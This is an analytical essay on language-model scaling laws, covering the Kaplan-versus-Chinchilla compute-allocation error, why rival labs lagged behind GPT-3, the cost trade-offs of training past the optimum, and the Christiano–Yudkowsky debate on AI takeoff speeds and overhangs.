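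The batch size caused trouble for a similar reason. At half a million tokens per step, a small model trained on the best budget for its size took only a few hundred steps, too few to train well. Once Porian and colleagues had tuned this and related settings, their fit predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same compute. They used a constant learning rate, so DeepMind's result doesn't depend on lowering the learning rate during training, although doing so does reduce the loss.

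The two studies disagree about how much of the error came from counting. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, but they compared their results with the adjusted figure of 0.73 and trained only tiny models. Porian and colleagues used over 900 training runs and about as much compute as OpenAI had, so their conclusion that the error was split among several causes is better supported. In both accounts, the faults were worst in the smallest models and almost disappeared in large ones. This distorted the lower end of the line and changed its slope, so the forecast became less accurate as scale increased.

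### Why it stood for two years

Developers did not discover the problem from their own models, because a model with too little data still has lower loss and higher scores as it grows. They could not tell from a single run how a smaller model trained on more data would have done with the same compute. Most labs also trained on close to the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
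|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| PaLM | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Even the 2020 laws recommended using more text as compute grew, in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.27. By that rule, a model with Megatron-Turing's compute should have trained on about 390 billion tokens, 1.3 times as many as GPT-3. Its developers used fewer tokens than GPT-3 had. Some labs were therefore copying the settings of a successful model more than they were applying a formula.

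The habit of training large models on too little data was also recent. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) lists 340 tokens per parameter for BERT and at least 106 for GPT-2, both far above 20, counting repeated passes over the same text. The paper argues that developers could train such models several times faster by rebalancing parameters and tokens. Researchers were already debating this balance before OpenAI's laws appeared.

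Checking the scaling law would have been cheap. Porian and colleagues report that a complete set of runs for estimating it took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP with a constant learning rate and 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP with a separate schedule for each run. At the price per operation implied by Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, these sets would have cost about $6,000 and $11,000, respectively. DeepMind's head-to-head comparison, with two runs of 10²¹ FLOP each, would have cost about $76,000 in total.

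Suppose the researchers' time added $200,000 to the cost of the more expensive set of runs. The check would still have been worth doing with only a one in twenty chance of finding an error that, once fixed, could save $4.7 million on a run like GPT-3's. DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta could all have paid for it, as could a start-up about to spend millions on one model. Porian and colleagues worked mainly at universities and used public supercomputers.

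The check was harder than this makes it sound, because a lab that repeated OpenAI's experiment with OpenAI's settings would have found nearly the same wrong answer, as Porian and colleagues did at their first step. The lab needed instead to choose a compute budget, train models of several sizes from start to finish within it, and see which size did best. At 10²¹ FLOP, the corrected fit puts the difference between the two recommended models at only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to roughly a tenth of the compute. A busy team could easily have dismissed a gap that small unless it repeated the comparison at several budgets and noticed that the gap grew with compute.

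Careful readers had reasons to check the 2020 paper's conclusions. Kaplan and colleagues had acknowledged that their results on how much data a larger model needs disagreed with the Baidu team's. According to Porian and colleagues, a graph in the paper also showed that at many compute budgets the best run was about as long as the learning-rate warm-up, or shorter. OpenAI's own laws contradicted each other at scales not far beyond GPT-3's.

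Some labs had good reasons for keeping to 300 billion training tokens. Using the same amount of data as GPT-3 made it easier to see what a larger model added. Some, including Meta and the Chinese developers, were also short of text. Scarcity doesn't explain DeepMind's choice, because by late 2020 it already had enough text to train a model like Chinchilla.

This delay differs from the slow response to scaling itself. Labs that hesitated to build a large model could say they doubted the evidence or the value of the result. By 2021 these labs had accepted the evidence and were spending millions of dollars on the basis of it, so they had good reason to test its advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. For labs with plenty of text, inertia is the better explanation. The inertia was mild, though, because the error was subtle and following the old advice still produced better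 models each time.

A team that included several of the people who had trained Gopher published the correction 26 months after OpenAI published its laws. Other labs may have found the same thing earlier and kept it private, but the models they announced before March 2022 show no sign of it.

### Training past the optimum

Practice changed quickly after that. In a 2022 essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted that PaLM would remain the dense Transformer with the most parameters. According to Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter*, Tsinghua's GLM-130B, from mid-2022, was trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 3 per parameter. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023, was trained on 22.4 tokens per parameter.

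Developers then went well beyond 20 tokens per parameter because of the cost of running models, which the 2022 paper had touched on but not included in its formula. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays each time someone uses it.

The corrected formula shows how the trade works. Chinchilla needed about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A model with half as many parameters could reach the same loss if it trained on 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take

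6 × 35 billion × 3.65 trillion ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

which is 30% more. But running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so the smaller one saves 70 billion operations on every token it processes. It makes up for its extra training after

1.8 × 10²³ / 7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each. After that, every request is a saving. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, made this argument in full, with real prices as well as operations, and reached a similar conclusion: developers who expect around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer.

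Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that, in models whose weights are public, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those a model uses for each token) had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022, or about thirtyfold in three years. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a researcher's table last updated in February 2026, includes examples from 2024. Microsoft's Phi-3 medium, a dense model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, or about 340 per parameter. DBRX, a sparse model from the software company Databricks, trained on 12 trillion tokens, or 91 per parameter and 333 per active parameter.

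To test how far this could go, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimates how much extra text helps at extreme ones. A developer who relied on the 2022 formula at those ratios would risk repeating the mistake of 2020 by extrapolating far beyond the experiments.

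## Inertia or caution: the explanations compared across labs

The table below gives the timing of ten large dense models, counted from 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It leaves out EleutherAI and BigScience because they depended on donated chips and could not simply have decided to train sooner.

| Developer | Model | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | End of training | Announcement | Training lag | Publication lag |
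|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Gopher | 1.8 | December 2020 | December 2021 | 7 months | 18 months |
| Huawei | PanGu-α | 0.2 or 1.6 | By April 2021 | April 2021 | 7–11 months | 11 months |
| Naver | HyperCLOVA | 0.2–2.2 | By May 2021 | May 2021 | 12 months at most | 12 months |
| AI21 | Jurassic-1 | 1.0 | About June 2021 | August 2021 | About 12 months | 14 months |
| Inspur | Yuan 1.0 | 1.1 | About July 2021 | October 2021 | About 14 months | 16–17 months |
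| Microsoft and NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing | 2.7 | About July 2021 | October 2021 | About 14 months | 16–17 months |
| Google | LaMDA | 0.4–1.1 | By September 2021 | May 2021 (demonstration), January 2022 (paper) | 15 months at most | 12 or 20 months |
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Probably about 1 | About September 2021 | December 2021 | About 16 months | 18–19 months |
| Google | PaLM | 8.0 | About the end of 2021 | April 2022 | About 19 months | 22 months |
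| Meta | OPT-175B | 1.4 | January 2022 | May 2022 | 19 months | 23 months |

Cottier estimated the end dates for Jurassic-1, Yuan 1.0, Megatron-Turing and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. He also found evidence that Google had a large dense model before PaLM. Google researchers used a 137-billion-parameter model in a September 2021 paper and later identified it as the model behind LaMDA. Google therefore had a model of roughly GPT-3's class within about 15 months, although Cottier thinks it was probably weaker overall.

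The richest companies were not the fastest. AI21, a start-up, finished training six or seven months before Google finished PaLM and Meta finished OPT-175B.

The other labs may look late partly because OpenAI was early. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months sooner than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. By that estimate, a model of that scale would have been due in about April 2021 without OpenAI's push, close to when several of these labs finished theirs. But this is weak evidence, because he averaged the dates from three rough methods, which gave July 2020, May 2021 and June 2022.

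### Disbelief in scaling

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to follow OpenAI but did not share its faith in scaling. He thought Google Brain cared too much about near-term products, and built sparse models mainly because it might use them in Google Translate. In his view, DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by finding the right algorithm for one function of the brain at a time, and would spend heavily on an algorithm only after it had shown promise.

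His evidence was mostly indirect. He pointed to researchers' contempt for scaling on Twitter and to the lack of results. By 26 October 2020, nearly five months after the GPT-3 paper, he knew of no other dense model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind started training Gopher the next month, and outsiders could not distinguish a lab that was still preparing its training text from one that had rejected scaling.

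Gwern also forecast that few organisations would change their research philosophy and that an arms race was unlikely. He suggested watching whether anyone joined in beyond the usual developers of large models, such as Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, DeepMind and Facebook. Within about 16 months, Huawei, Naver, AI21, Inspur and Baidu, none of which he had listed, had all trained models with more parameters than GPT-3. By May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling, but that most researchers still had no interest in it and many were hostile.

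Gwern may have been right about what these labs believed in early 2020 but wrong that they would keep believing it. Their disbelief was caution if their researchers had studied the scaling curves and expected them to bend, and inertia if they simply preferred clever algorithms. Gwern offers little evidence about which kind of doubt prevailed in either lab. Informed doubt was possible, since he had read the scaling papers himself and still suspected that the curves were starting to bend.

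### The run against the budget

A training run costing $5 million to $10 million was tiny compared with the research spending of the largest companies. Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, reported spending $27.6 billion on research and development in 2020. Microsoft reported spending $19.3 billion in the financial year ending June 2020.

| | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| A $5 million run, as a share of annual research spending | 0.018% | 0.026% |
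| A $10 million run | 0.036% | 0.052% |
| All computing for GPT-3, including experiments ($49 million, Cottier's estimate) | 0.18% | 0.25% |
| Time the company took to spend $10 million on research | 3.2 hours | 4.6 hours |

These totals make the decision look easier than it was for a research director. Alphabet's spending also covered search, phones, self-driving cars and the salaries of thousands of engineers. A director with a hypothetical computing budget of $50 million a year would have had to spend a fifth of it on a $10 million run, and nearly all of it on a project like OpenAI's.

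The first run was also likely to lead to more expensive ones. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a lab that spent $12 million on a leading model in 2020 would have needed about $70 million in 2022 and $400 million in 2024. But a lab could have stopped after any of these runs, so the later costs were a weak reason to refuse the first.

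### The case for waiting

In May 2020 no large language model had succeeded as a product. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 only in June, and nobody outside the company knew how much customers would pay. Google was already using smaller language models to improve search, and it had no product that needed a model as large as GPT-3.

Waiting also made the computing cheaper. By Cottier's estimates, OPT-175B's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's and ended about 27 months later, so the cost halved roughly every nine or ten months. Much of that fall came in one step, when NVIDIA's A100 replaced the V100. Cottier calculates that the A100 could be up to six times as efficient for this work, and in 2022 Google's cloud service charged similar prices for the two chips. A lab expecting a delivery of new chips therefore had a good reason to wait.

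Labs could also use the chips they already had for other work. GPT-3's computation would have taken 84 days on the chips used to train Meena, enough time for about eight training runs like T5's, or 28 like GShard's.

The first attempt might also have failed. Cottier assumes that a whole project takes about three times as much computing as its final run, with a 90% interval of two to five times. A researcher at an AI company told him that ten times would not be shocking for a team learning to do it from scratch.

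It was even harder to judge how useful a lower loss would be. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists several ways scaling could have failed. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, far larger models or a different design. Gwern, who favoured scaling, wrote that neither he nor anyone he knew of could say what a model with up to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would be able to do.

He also overestimated how far the loss had already fallen. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 was in bits and the 1.73 in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. The two models were also predicting different text. If an enthusiast who had studied the numbers closely could make this mistake, a busy manager could hardly have judged a model's value from its loss.

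A simple calculation shows how such doubts affect the decision. Suppose that the final run costs $10 million. Cottier's factor of three for experiments and failures raises the computing bill to $30 million. He estimates that computing makes up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries, so the whole project costs about $35 million. Suppose also that a successful model is worth $200 million to the company and a failed one is worth nothing. If p is the probability of success, the project is worth more than it costs when

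p × $200 million > $35 million, so p > 17.5%

If success is worth $1 billion, the amount Microsoft had committed to OpenAI in 2019, the threshold falls to 3.5%.

However, the company could also wait a year. Suppose that another lab will have shown by then whether the idea works, and that cheaper chips will have cut the cost to $15 million. The company then pays only if the idea works, but by being late it loses a share s of the benefit V. In millions of dollars, starting now is better when

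pV − 35 > p × ((1 − s)V − 15), so p > 35 / (sV + 15)

| Share of the benefit lost by waiting a year | Probability needed to start now if success is worth $200 million | Probability needed if success is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |

Suppose a manager gave the project a 40% chance of success, valued success at $200 million, and thought a year's delay would reduce that value by a fifth. That manager should have waited, even though the project was worth more than it cost. A manager who valued success at $1 billion but agreed about everything else should have started at once. The decision depends mostly on the size of the benefit. The benefit figures here are invented, and nobody in 2020 had good ones.

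This argument for waiting became much weaker once OpenAI had run the experiment. After the GPT-3 paper, and especially after the demonstrations of July 2020, labs would learn less about whether such a model could work by waiting another year. Chips would still get cheaper, but in this example that saves only $20 million, a tenth of a $200 million benefit. If labs were being reasonably cautious, we would therefore expect them to hold back until the middle of 2020 and then train a model as soon as they could.

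A well-funded lab needed about 7 to 12 months to prepare and train a model like GPT-3. If caution had held labs back until GPT-3 showed what scaling could do, they should have had similar models about that long after its release. DeepMind, Huawei, Naver and AI21 roughly fit that prediction. Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B came too late to fit it, unless those companies doubted that even a model with GPT-3's abilities would be worth much to them.

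In at least one other case, outsiders moved at a similar speed after a lab had shown that something was possible. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small team of academics with only limited public information nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

### Chips and skill

Cottier ranks access to computing power as the largest obstacle to building GPT-3-class models, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He estimates that computing accounts for 64% to 98% of the combined cost of computing and salaries (90% interval). The other ingredients were cheap by comparison. Rethink Priorities estimates that salaries cost $1.7 million for the average project and that gathering GPT-3's raw text cost about $660,000.

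Few people had trained models with billions of parameters, so the skills were scarcer than salaries alone would indicate. Cottier calculates that ten engineers on $150,000 a year would cost only $750,000 for six months. He estimates that four people with two years of such experience between them could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022 with $10 million of computing. Doing it for $2 million would have required the staff and hardware of a leading lab, because less experienced teams waste more computing on failed runs and inefficient software.

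These obstacles explain why universities and small companies rarely built such models, but not the delay at companies that owned large clusters and employed experienced engineers. In Cottier's cost model, a company that owns its chips pays only about 30% of the rental price. If access to chips and skill had determined the order, Google and Meta should have finished well before AI21.

A research team at a rich company may still have to wait months for computing time. But the company decides who gets it, so the shortage partly reflects how much its leaders value the project.

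Waiting for new hardware and software is a better explanation. It partly accounts for why PaLM and Megatron-Turing, both far larger than GPT-3, came late. It doesn't explain why neither Google nor Microsoft first trained a smaller dense model on the chips it already had.

### Fear of harm and embarrassment

There is good evidence that concern about harm or bad publicity delayed labs in publishing papers about their models and letting people use them, but almost none that it directly delayed training. The main example is Gopher, whose year-long wait for publication Cottier attributes partly to worry about misuse. Testing and writing could account for the roughly three or four months that Google, Meta, and Microsoft with NVIDIA took to announce PaLM, OPT-175B and Megatron-Turing. At DeepMind, concern about harm was even a reason to train large models, since Irving and his colleagues wanted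 them for safety research.

OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about speeding up the development of advanced AI. The employee who told Toby Shevlane about the delay described the wait as tense, because a rival publishing first would have been damaging. The rivals were further behind than the employee feared. By Cottier's dates, DeepMind finished Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3.

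Fear of releasing models may have indirectly delayed training them, since a company that doesn't expect to let anyone use a model has less reason to pay to train one. This explanation fits Google best, because it refused to release Meena and Brin later admitted the fear.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted in May 2022 that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models. He later marked this as his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in his account its popularity panicked the other companies into dropping their restraint. They may never have examined the risks carefully. But careful companies might also have changed course, because they had more to lose by holding back once ChatGPT succeeded.

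### Which labs fit which account

A lab that waited out of reasonable caution should have run cheap tests, recorded its reasons at the time and acted when the evidence changed. The table compares what is publicly known about each lab with these criteria.

| Developer | Evidence from before its large model | Best explanation of the training lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Work on larger language models probably under way before GPT-3 | Time needed for the work |
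| Huawei, Naver, AI21, Inspur | Little public evidence from before GPT-3 | Mostly time needed for the work |
| NVIDIA | Trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019 | Software, new hardware and a much larger target |
| Microsoft | Scott's 2019 email about small teams and low ambition | Inertia before 2019, then reliance on OpenAI |
| Google | Meena's results and a published case for sparse models | Caution at first, then increasingly inertia |
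| Baidu | Its own scaling study and cost projection | Unclear, perhaps the loss of the researchers involved |
| Meta | Dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and much larger sparse ones | Probably inertia or lack of interest |

DeepMind's lag in training language models after May 2020 needs little explanation. Before then, the company had been slow to take them up, and its preference for other research looks more like inertia than a decision based on tests.

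The case for caution is best documented at Google, whose researchers tested sparse models and published their reasons for preferring them. But after GPT-3, a cautious lab would also have trained a large dense model for comparison, and Google could have done so in 2020. LaMDA shortens the period that could be attributed to inertia, although Google built it for conversation rather than to test scaling.

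Cottier similarly thinks Google's delay had more to do with a belief that scaling up language models was uninteresting than with a lack of ability. He ranks OpenAI as having paid the most attention to scaling, followed by DeepMind and then Google. Consistent with this, Turc doubts that a model like GPT-3 would have been a priority at Google.

The evidence against Meta is more circumstantial. Meta started the OPT project nearly 17 months after the GPT-3 paper, finished it in only 78 days, and gave no public reason for not starting earlier. It may have seen no reason to hurry, because it gave OPT-175B to researchers and did not sell it. Its earlier models also show that its researchers were not ignoring scale altogether.

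Inertia explains Microsoft's slowness to scale until its 2019 deal with OpenAI, after which it had less need of its own model. Scott's email, written before OpenAI published the scaling laws, is the clearest admission of inertia from any of these companies.

New documents could change these judgements. An internal memo showing that Google or Meta tested a dense model in 2020 and rejected it for stated reasons would make caution a much more plausible explanation.

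The bet also looks safer in hindsight than it was. Kaplan and colleagues' central estimate was that their laws would contradict each other at about three times GPT-3's compute. PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute and still improved on earlier models, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2020. The table of lags lists only models that developers finished and announced, so it can't show how often such projects failed.

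The payoff was even harder to foresee. Gwern wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular ChatGPT would become. By the time it appeared, a copy of GPT-3 from 2020 would have been out of date, since developers could match it with a smaller model and cheaper chips. Most of its remaining value would have been the experience of the people who had built it. A manager who valued the project at $1 billion in 2020 might have been right, but would have struggled to justify that figure at the time.

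The maximum loss was much easier to see. If a project as expensive as OpenAI's had failed completely, Alphabet or Microsoft would have lost at most about a quarter of one per cent of a year's research spending.

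## Whether the delay shows that AI labs leave easy gains unused

When many well-funded firms compete, each has a reason to make a profitable improvement before a rival does. If AI companies behave this way, large gains shouldn't go unused for long, and AI should improve in many modest steps with few sudden jumps. The slow response to the scaling laws looks like a counterexample. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated this expectation in 2021 and used GPT-3 as one of their examples.

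### Christiano's argument from profit

In "Takeoff speeds", an essay he wrote in February 2018 while working at OpenAI, Christiano argued that AI progress would be gradual. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to enormous ones. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Christiano inherited the gradualist position from the economist Robin Hanson but gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

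The transcript of the debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) quotes the essay's main economic argument. Christiano argued that if someone can raise a sum X to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone else to raise X/2 six months earlier and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned six months of enormous profits.

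The same reasoning applies to the cheaper project, and to one that costs half as much again. If spending on the largest project doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, and a hundredfold increase takes

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years

The six months and the factor of two are only illustrative, but the argument rules out a hundredfold jump within a few months. It assumes that a model at half the price is worth nearly as much, and that developers know this, can raise the money, and can keep the profits.

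### Yudkowsky's objections

MIRI (2021), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript on 22 November, about two months after the conversation. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI usually comes before a better one, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. The weaker AI may also fail to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million. Language models fit this point fairly well, since Turing-NLG and Megatron-LM used much of the same technology as GPT-3 but set off no comparable rush.

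Yudkowsky also objected that Christiano's argument rules out secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel describes as facts that someone could discover but few people yet know. If there were no secrets, nobody could spend $1 billion on computing for the right approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He thought history showed otherwise, since the Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of all spending on transport and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research. In his view, there is often too little investment in the crucial work for two teams to be trying the same thing.

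Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as one of the jumps that Hanson's way of thinking had failed to anticipate. He said that many abilities seemed to start working at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also predicted that people would later describe GPT-3 as a forerunner of more powerful systems and conclude that progress had been gradual all along.

Yudkowsky next cited Codex, a programming model OpenAI had developed from GPT-3, which he said had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano disagreed, saying that models become more useful fairly smoothly as they grow and that the first demonstration is usually too weak to be worth much. He guessed that Codex would soon earn under $10 million a year and that its revenue would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or improved greatly within two. Christiano complained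 that Yudkowsky couldn't claim credit for either outcome if his view allowed both.

### What counts as a jump

Christiano did not expect smooth progress everywhere, because he thought large improvements were easier to make where people had spent little. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory taking up work previously done by individual programmers. He estimated that spending on the relevant technologies was perhaps $1 billion a year and expected it to rise until skilled people, not money, were the limit. By then, he argued, the leading projects would already have made the easy improvements.

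On that view, a jump in language models in 2020 is not very surprising, because few companies had spent much on them. But this defense also limits his argument. If competition removes large gains only after everyone can see the profits, it does not rule out a large jump by the first lab to try an unproven approach. Yudkowsky expected the most dangerous system to come from such an approach.

The size of GPT-3's jump depends on which model it is compared with. Google's Meena, announced four months earlier, had used about a third as much compute as GPT-3, which is close to the pattern Christiano described. But most of Meena's compute went to repeated passes through the same conversations. Turing-NLG was closer to GPT-3 in design and purpose, and it probably used about a twentieth as much compute as GPT-3. By that comparison, OpenAI's lead was larger than the tenfold lead in Yudkowsky's example,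 although OpenAI spent millions of dollars instead of a billion.

In a comment on the transcript, Christiano listed labs' failure to invest in scaling among the observations that seemed to support Yudkowsky, but said he saw significantly more evidence on the other side. In October, Yudkowsky had called one result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). In November, though, he cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. If the report was true, he said, it refuted Christiano's view of present-day AI, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into that problem.

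The participants in the September 2021 conversation could not discuss Gopher, because DeepMind was still keeping it secret. Knowing about it would have helped Christiano. Outsiders knew of only a handful of models like GPT-3 at the time, but DeepMind had already had a larger one for nine months.

In December, alongside Gopher, DeepMind announced a smaller model that looked up passages in a database, and claimed that it predicted text as well as GPT-3 after less than a tenth of the training compute. This raised a different challenge to Christiano, who had said that within a few years he would be very surprised to see a clever idea help as much as four times the compute. This one did not surprise him. He wrote that looking up relevant text obviously helps a model predict text, and that part of the gain came from finding nearly identical passages. He expected a much smaller benefit on practical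 tasks.

### Jones's hundredfold jump

In July 2020 the researcher Andy Jones asked, in a post titled "Are we in an AI overhang?", whether companies could already build something far more powerful than GPT-3. An overhang exists when people have been able to build a technology for some time without realising it, so the first group to try can make a sudden leap. If there was an overhang in 2020, the labs were leaving an enormous gain unused.

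Jones started from GPT-3's cost, an estimated $5 million of computing and perhaps another $10 million of labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. Jones therefore thought it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute. He expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

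The computing might also have been cheaper than it looked. Jones calculated that V100 chips at $10,000 each cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, if their owner spreads the price over a year. A consumer graphics card running at its top speed would cost about $25. At those two prices, the chips for 100 times GPT-3's compute come to

364,000 × $1,000 ≈ $360 million, or 364,000 × $25 ≈ $9 million

Jones treated the lower price as a minimum that nobody would reach in practice. He reasoned that if computing had been that cheap, someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

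He listed several other obstacles. GPT-3 had used about 500 chip-years, and 500 V100s were about 1% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in a quarter, so a year-long run with a hundred times the compute would have taken a whole quarter's supply. OpenAI's own scaling laws were expected to contradict each other at about three times GPT-3's compute. Patents don't protect a trained model from imitation, so if several companies built one, competition could drive their profits towards zero.

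Jones doubted that competition would deter companies while there was so much human work for the models to replace, but competition may have mattered more than he thought. If a model would be worth billions to its users but earn its developer very little, a company can sensibly decline to build it. Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he and Christiano tried to frame a bet on Codex, noting that several competing companies could earn far less than the value they created.

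No project using a hundred times GPT-3's compute appeared. PaLM came out nearly two years after GPT-3 and used about eight times as much compute. Compute therefore grew about threefold a year, somewhat slower than the fourfold in Christiano's illustration. At PaLM's pace, a hundredfold increase would have taken four years.

Nine months after the post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and said that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed that others would react to GPT-3 as he did, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed that companies could afford far larger models, but wrote that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought. He still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold increase within 18 months, and PaLM came close to that.

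Gwern offered a related explanation in 2021. He argued that GPT-3 had used up the slack in an ordinary industrial research budget, and he thought no relevant company was ready to make the commitment needed to go much further.

Compute grew gradually after GPT-3, as Christiano forecast, but the absence of a hundredfold larger run is weaker support for his reasoning. If Jones was right about the budgets, growth was gradual because companies were reluctant to spend, so a company more willing to spend could still make a sudden jump later. If the run wasn't worth $1 billion, the companies left nothing valuable unused, but nobody could tell in 2020 whether it was worth that much.

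### How far ahead GPT-3 was

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three other estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Months ahead of expectation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five trend lines for training compute | 25 | 30% |
| Upper edge of the same data | 2 | 50% |
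| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% |

The average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier got the five trend lines by changing the settings of an interactive chart from the research group Epoch AI to include different groups of models. He extended each line with a straight edge until it reached GPT-3's compute. His estimates ranged from 9 to 75 months.

Half the weight comes from a rougher reading of that chart. Cottier saw by eye that some language models lay about ten times above the trend, and concluded that a leading model could be expected to do so. He therefore looked for when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was only two months after GPT-3 appeared. Based on the trend lines alone, GPT-3 would have looked two years early. The correction is sensible because GPT-3 was a record-setting model, but he did not calculate how unusual a tenfold departure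 was.

The interval is also too narrow. Cottier gave each of the three figures a margin of 10 months, which was the standard deviation of four of his five trend estimates. One standard deviation on either side covers about 68% of a normal distribution, not 90%. He also combined the three figures as though their errors were independent, although two came from the same chart, and he acknowledged that this made the result look more certain than it was. Correcting the margins alone widens the interval to roughly 1 to 21 months. If the errors are also correlated, the interval runs from a few months behind the trend to more than two years ahead of it.

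He also estimated that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He gave the same estimate for how long another lab would have taken to discover GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither. He started from the 11 months and adjusted it after hearing from Iulia Turc, formerly of Google, Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, and an unnamed researcher at an AI safety lab, who guessed that GPT-3 had moved other labs forward by about a year.

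That guess is also the 12-month opinion in the table, so Cottier counted it in both estimates. He cut the figure to six months, partly because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and interest in language models had been growing since 2018, faster than the older trend would show. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either company's plans. The six-month figure is an informed guess, and it can't confirm the 11-month figure because he derived it from that figure.

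### How large a gap each side needs

On Cottier's chart, the compute used for language models grew about 6.3-fold a year, so an 11-month delay corresponds to about a 5-fold increase in compute. His interval of 5 to 17 months corresponds to increases of 2-fold to 14-fold. The low end matches Christiano's example of a rival with half the money, and the high end exceeds the tenfold lead in Yudkowsky's example, so the interval can't settle their dispute, even without being widened.

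Neither man set a threshold for this episode, but their arguments suggest rough ones.

| Measure | If labs take most gains | If labs leave large gains | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for well-funded rivals to match a public success | About a year or less | Two years or more | 7 to 19 months |
| Leader's advantage in compute on the same approach | 2 to 4 times | 10 times or more | 3 to 20 times |
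| Saving overlooked in a method that labs already use | Less than 4 times | 10 times or more | 1.6 to 2.9 times |

The strongest evidence for Christiano's side comes from events after May 2020. Once OpenAI had shown what a very large model could do, several companies built one in about the time the work required. If Cottier's estimate of six months is roughly right, DeepMind and Google would not have been far behind even without GPT-3. It is hard to call a gain neglected if several rivals would have found it within a year and a half.

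The years before GPT-3 fit the picture of efficient competition less well, because Baidu and most other companies left the 2017 result largely unused for more than two years. The lack of a known profit was a fair reason not to train a $10 million model, but a much weaker reason not to run the cheap experiments that could have tested the result on Transformers.

The copied token counts are harder to excuse, because the labs were already paying for large models and could have found the mistake with a cheap test. Christiano expected the leading projects to have already made the easy improvements, and he was wrong here. His numerical threshold still held, because the saving was less than fourfold for both GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing.

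So labs can overlook a saving of two or three times for about two years. This episode contains no clear case of a tenfold saving that lasted as long, unless Jones's hundredfold run would have been worth its price. But small savings multiply. Three independent ones of 2.2 times each make

2.2³ ≈ 10.6

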